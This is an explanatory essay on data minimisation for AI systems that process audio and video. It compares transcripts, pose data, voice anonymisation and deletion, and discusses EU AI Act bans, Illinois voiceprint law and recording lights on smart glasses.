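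An AI system that records only on request receives nothing between requests. Ten requests of ten seconds each total 100 seconds, or less than 0.2% of a 16-hour day. The system still receives everything in those clips, including bystanders who made no request. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta sued over smart glasses privacy claims*, Meta's smart glasses work roughly this way, starting when the wearer presses the camera button or says "Hey Meta". But Meta stores the voice recordings on its servers by default for up to a year, and users can't opt out. An assistant that records only on request also can't help with anything that happened earlier, such as the name of someone the user met a minute ago.

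Processing a recording on the device keeps it away from a company's servers and staff. eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reports that contractors may examine images and videos that people share with Meta AI. Meta told the BBC that it filters the material first, for example by blurring faces, but sources in the investigation said the safeguards don't always work. The drawback of on-device processing is that a small model on a pair of glasses is less capable than a large one in a data centre.

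Keeping a recording on the device limits what a capable AI system can infer only when a narrow program processes the recording and passes on a small result, as the fall detector does. If the capable system itself runs on the device, it still has access to the whole recording.

Giving an AI system a transcript instead of audio removes pitch, loudness, breath, room echo and the sound of keys. The transcript can't be used to run a voice-based test for Parkinson's disease or to recover an email that someone typed during the call. The program that produces the transcript still receives the sound, so it should do nothing but transcribe and then delete the audio. A general-purpose model that is asked to transcribe a recording still receives all of the audio.

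A transcript alone can reveal a lot about a speaker. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested whether language models could infer personal details, such as where people lived and what they earned, from their Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, counting only details that human readers had also been able to infer. Removing names and places with a commercial tool made the guesses less accurate but didn't prevent them. Vocabulary may also show signs of age or dementia, and so may pauses if the transcript gives a time for each word.

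Transcripts leave out tone of voice, which can show whether "fine" means agreement or fury. Speech-recognition software also makes mistakes, often more with unfamiliar accents or speech impairments, and an AI system can't correct them without the audio.

### Removing detail from video

Pose data replaces a video of a person with the positions of their joints. This removes the face, the clothes, the furniture and anything on a screen. A physiotherapy app can still check whether someone bends a knee far enough, but it can't detect an obstacle they are about to trip over.

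Poses can identify people by the way they walk, and they can reveal more if they include the fingers. Researchers worked out most of what nearly all their participants typed in virtual reality from recordings of their avatars' hands, and an avatar's hand is little more than pose data with a surface added. The app doesn't need finger positions to track a knee exercise, so it should discard them before the data reaches the AI system.

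Lowering the resolution removes small details first, such as text and distant faces. The drawback is that the system can no longer read a label or recognise a small object. How far the resolution must drop depends on the inference being prevented. A large enough reduction made PINs much harder to recover, but gait systems can recognise people from tiny outlines.

Shrinking the picture may do even less to hide a pulse. Many programs shrink a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, which is also how the pulse methods find the signal. Lowering the frame rate would work better. With one frame every five seconds, an analyst could no longer count heartbeats, though the video would still show who was in the room.

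These examples are a reason to choose the resolution based on what the task needs. A designer can lower the resolution until the system starts to perform the task less well, then settle just above that point. Starting from a list of things to hide would again risk leaving something out.

### Changing the voice

Voice anonymisation alters a recording so that the speaker sounds like someone else while the words stay the same. A typical program separates the speech into its words, its pitch and numbers that describe the speaker's voice. It then replaces those numbers with an invented speaker's and generates new speech.

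The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of public contests that began in 2020, measures how well voice anonymisation programs hide the speaker and how much they damage the speech. To test how well the speaker is hidden, the organisers have recognition software judge whether two recordings come from the same person. They adjust the software until it wrongly accepts different speakers at the same rate as it wrongly rejects matching ones. This shared error rate is called the equal error rate. A rate of 0% means perfect recognition, and 50% means the software is only guessing. The software is trained on speech anonymised by the same method, so it has a fair chance of recognising the speakers.

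*The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, gives results for six example systems. The equal error rate was about 5% for the original voices, and the most protective system raised it to about 34%. With that system, speech-recognition software got about 4% of the words wrong, up from 2%. The accuracy of software for recognising four emotions fell from about 71% to 38%, where guessing would score 25%.

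Whether losing the emotion matters depends on the task. It makes no difference to someone dictating a shopping list, but a counsellor reviewing a recorded session would miss much of the important information.

Even 34% is well short of the 50% that guessing would give, and better recognition software can lower it further. In a follow-up contest, *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025), teams tried to recognise speakers through the disguises from the earlier round. The best entries cut the equal error rate by 25% to 44%, depending on the disguise, which would bring 34% down to between 19% and 26%. A disguise that works against today's software may therefore fail against next year's, but no software can recover a voice from a transcript.

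Rahman and colleagues pointed out that hiding who is speaking doesn't automatically hide their age or accent. The words also remain, so a coworker might recognise the speaker by a favourite phrase.

### Deleting the recording

Deleting recordings quickly removes the least information, because the AI system has already received the whole recording. It does prevent later uses. Nobody can reanalyze a deleted recording with better software, and a system that keeps nothing from last month can't compare a person's voice then with their voice today. Such comparisons can reveal changes in a person's depression.

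Limiting the recordings an AI system receives also leaves less data to steal. In *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues (2026) reviewed 65 articles on the ethics and law of medical voice data. According to several of the articles, large stores of recordings are more likely to be leaked or sold on.

Deletion has to cover the assistant's notes as well as the audio file. If the assistant has written "sounded unwell on Tuesday" in its notes, deleting Tuesday's recording leaves that conclusion in place and removes the evidence someone could use to correct it. Deletion also doesn't undo any training that used the recording. The main drawback of deleting early is that people can't check what was said.

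### A meeting assistant that takes notes

Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to summarize its video meetings and list the decisions and who promised to do what. The task requires the words spoken and the name of each speaker. The table compares three ways of supplying them.

| What the assistant could learn | Raw audio | Noise-suppressed audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people said | Yes | Yes, with some risk of lost words | Yes, with recognition errors |
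| What someone typed during the call | Possibly, with enough typing | Probably much less | No |
| Traces of the room and the computer | Yes | Probably fewer | No |
| Gender, accent and age | Yes, with varying accuracy | Much the same | Only from the words |
| Signs of illness | Weak | Weak | Only from the words and any recorded pauses |
| Tone of voice | Yes | Yes | No |

The largest risk with raw audio comes from typing with the microphone on, for example when a participant answers an email during the meeting. Okada and colleagues recovered readable text from about a minute of typing on a call, but with noise suppression turned off. The keyboard studies didn't measure how much text can be recovered with suppression at full strength, so the entry in the table is a guess.

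Engineers design noise suppression to preserve speech, so it leaves in most of what a voice reveals about the speaker. Compared with raw audio, suppressed audio reveals much less about what a company's employees type, but almost as much about their health and accents.

The transcript removes the most information and still supplies what the notes require. But it loses the sarcasm in "great, another deadline" and may record "fifteen thousand" as "fifty thousand". One remedy is to keep the audio for a day or two where participants can replay it but the assistant can't. The company could also test whether the assistant needs the sound by having staff compare notes made from audio with notes made from transcripts, without telling them which is which.

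Labeling a transcript with speakers' names can undo some of the protection, because many transcription tools tell speakers apart by building and comparing numerical profiles of their voices. These profiles are often unnecessary, because when everyone joins a call from a separate account, the call service can label each sentence by account without analyzing anyone's voice. People who share a microphone in a meeting room are harder to separate.

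*Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) describes a lawsuit that began in September 2026 over Zoom's AI Companion. The plaintiffs claim that AI Companion builds voice profiles to tell speakers apart. They say guests without Zoom accounts saw only a notice that it had been turned on, and that Zoom left it to the meeting's host to obtain consent. They also say they gave short, unlabelled voice samples to a Zoom developer tool that reportedly uses the same technology, and that the tool matched each sample to the right person throughout a recorded meeting. No court has found these allegations to be true.

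Other note-taking tools face similar complaints. In *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, the privacy lawyer Ruehr discusses claims that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations and that Granola's tool joined calls without the participants' knowledge. Ruehr advises companies to treat such products as devices that capture communications and carry the legal risks of wiretapping. A transcript wouldn't solve either problem, since the first is about what the company later does with the data and the second is about whether anyone agreed to the recording.

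### The European Union's bans

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates what AI systems do with recordings, while data-protection law governs whether a company may make them. Two of the Act's bans cover inferences discussed in earlier sections. Both have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

The first covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, "work" has a broad meaning that includes hiring. The law firm CMS gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers were concerned about the power employers and schools have over people and about the technology's poor reliability. The evidence on reading emotion from faces supports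 the concern about reliability.

The exceptions are narrow. A safety reason has to concern life or health, so preventing fraud doesn't count, and the medical exception doesn't extend to general monitoring of stress or burnout. Fatigue isn't an emotion under the Act, so employers can use systems that detect drowsy pilots and drivers. The ban doesn't protect a shop's customers, but the guidelines say that a shop that monitors them must make sure it isn't tracking its employees.

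The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, but not those inferred from written text. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system whose main purpose is something else, such as a meeting transcriber that can also infer emotions. A company that gives its meeting assistant only text avoids that uncertainty, but the assistant could still lawfully report that an employee's messages seem resentful.

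The second ban covers systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. It doesn't cover age, income or illness, so estimating a stranger's income from their voice may break other laws but not this ban. A list of questions that a model must refuse has the same weakness, because it doesn't cover anything left off the list.

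*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Both bans survive in the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The amendment postpones detailed requirements for developers of systems that the Act permits but classes as high-risk, including emotion recognition outside work and education. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) moves that date to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As of December 2026, the bans are in force, but most of the duties for the remaining emotion-recognition systems are a year away.

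Older data-protection law can fill some of the gap. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken several of that law's principles by using AI to analyse emotions in customers' and employees' voices, and ordered the bank to stop the analysis.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois regulates the collection of biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, face or hand, according to the law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Before taking any of these, a company has to explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and then get the person's written permission. People can sue companies that don't.

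The possible penalties have shrunk. Until 2024, a company could owe damages for every scan. The law firm Reed Smith gives the amounts as $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for an intentional one. At $1,000 a scan, an employee who gave a fingerprint four times a day could be owed $1 million after 250 working days. A 2024 amendment limited each person to a single recovery, and on 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already under way. The duties are unchanged, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

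Whether the law applies depends on what counts as a voiceprint, and an ordinary recording may not be one. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that a judge let an Illinois woman's claims against Meta proceed because it was still in dispute whether the company had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her. As AI systems improve, they will be able to identify people from more recordings, so a test based on that capability could cover more recordings each year. A company that receives only text is less exposed to this dispute.

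Consent can also make a very revealing recording lawful. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a separate lawsuit against Meta over voiceprints under California law, finding that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). Such permission shows that someone accepted the terms, but it is weaker evidence that they understood what a voice can reveal, since many people in the survey of voice inferences had never considered the question.

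### Recording lights on smart glasses

Smart glasses can record people who never accepted any terms. Meta (2026) describes its main safeguard for them, a white light on the front of the glasses that blinks briefly for a photo and continuously during a video. From the second generation onwards, covering the light disables the camera. In July 2026 Meta extended this so that the camera is also disabled if someone has tampered with or destroyed the light, and said it takes legal action against businesses that sell such tampering.

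Meta had to repair the check within weeks. Schenck (2026), in *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*, reports that the company released another update in August to close a gap, and that its head of wearables expects to need more updates. Meanwhile, Meta was reportedly testing a prototype that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) thinks may raise even more privacy concerns.

A working recording light lets bystanders who notice it turn away or stop typing, but it removes nothing from the recording. Orenbach and Wool left the light uncovered while they filmed people typing passwords, and their software could still use the video.

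A larger limitation is that bystanders cannot rely on the light on Meta's glasses to know when an AI system receives a picture of them. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) explains that the light signals photos, videos and live streams, but stays off when the camera supplies a picture to an AI feature, for instance to translate a menu. Only the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses lights up for every use of the camera.

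Meta's reason is that people would stop noticing a light that blinked all the time. That is plausible, and a picture that nobody saves does carry less risk. Instead of the light, Meta promises steps such as removing key identifying information. This again depends on someone knowing which information identifies people, and blurring a face still leaves the person's walk, clothes and typing hands visible. A second light in another colour could distinguish the two uses, though people might learn to ignore that too.

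### The case against tight limits

The users who gain most from a capable assistant often need the channels that reveal the most. Meta's example is a visually impaired person who asks the glasses where in the room the keys are. Pose data or a blurred picture would be useless for finding them. Recording only on request would work for the keys, but the assistant couldn't then warn the same person about a bicycle approaching from the left. A rule written for sighted people may deprive visually impaired people of a substitute for sight.

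Some disabled users need less recorded data than others. A deaf person who wants captions needs other people's words, but a narrow program on the device can supply them without storing anyone's voice. A general exemption for accessibility would not account for these differences, so it is better to set limits according to what each task needs.

In medicine, recordings are made to reveal hidden information. A model that uses a heart patient's phone call to estimate their risk of death relies on the breathing sounds and pauses that data minimisation would remove from an ordinary call. Illinois's biometric privacy law, BIPA, exempts some data collected for health care, but the limits of the exemption are uncertain. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* describes a dispute over whether it covers an eyewear company's tool for trying on glasses through a camera.

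Some of the articles that Malo and colleagues reviewed criticize privacy rules for stifling innovation. Others report that patients find constant recording intrusive, and that caregivers, whose voices are also recorded, have concerns too. These positions can be reconciled, because a patient can agree to record a set two-minute task each day for a heart clinic without agreeing to a microphone that runs all day. The short recording would probably also be easier to interpret.

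Strict deletion of recordings prevents useful inferences as well as harmful ones, and nobody can list all of either kind in advance. If hospitals had kept only transcripts of their calls, researchers could not have gone back to them to look for signs of heart failure in the voice. The best approach is probably to keep separate research collections, with volunteers who know what they are contributing to, instead of keeping everybody's calls in case they prove useful.

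Safety monitoring also has to balance privacy against usefulness. A fall detector that reports only yes or no protects privacy very well, but when it reports a fall, staff can't tell whether a resident is on the floor or has dropped a coat. If most alarms are false, staff may start to ignore them. The device could hold the last 30 seconds of video and release it only after an alarm. This would give up some privacy, but staff would see only a few 30-second clips a month instead of continuous video.

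An assistant can also do harm because it knows too little. On a helpline, a transcript that reads "I'm fine, honestly" may omit the sobbing that contradicts it. In a workshop, an assistant without a camera can't tell which object or place "put that one over there" refers to. Such losses can be measured, and where they are large, the task does need audio or video. The usual mistake is to assume this need without testing it, because the recordings are already available and cost nothing extra to send.

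Finally, a company may need sensitive data to find out whether its system treats people fairly. If it never records its users' accents, it can't easily discover that its transcripts are worse for some of them. The EU's July 2026 amendments let developers use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, wouldn't work. The developer has to restrict access to the data, may not pass it to anyone else, and must delete it once the bias is corrected. The same terms would suit a test of the meeting assistant in which volunteers with different accents supply recordings for a few weeks and the assistant then goes back to using transcripts.
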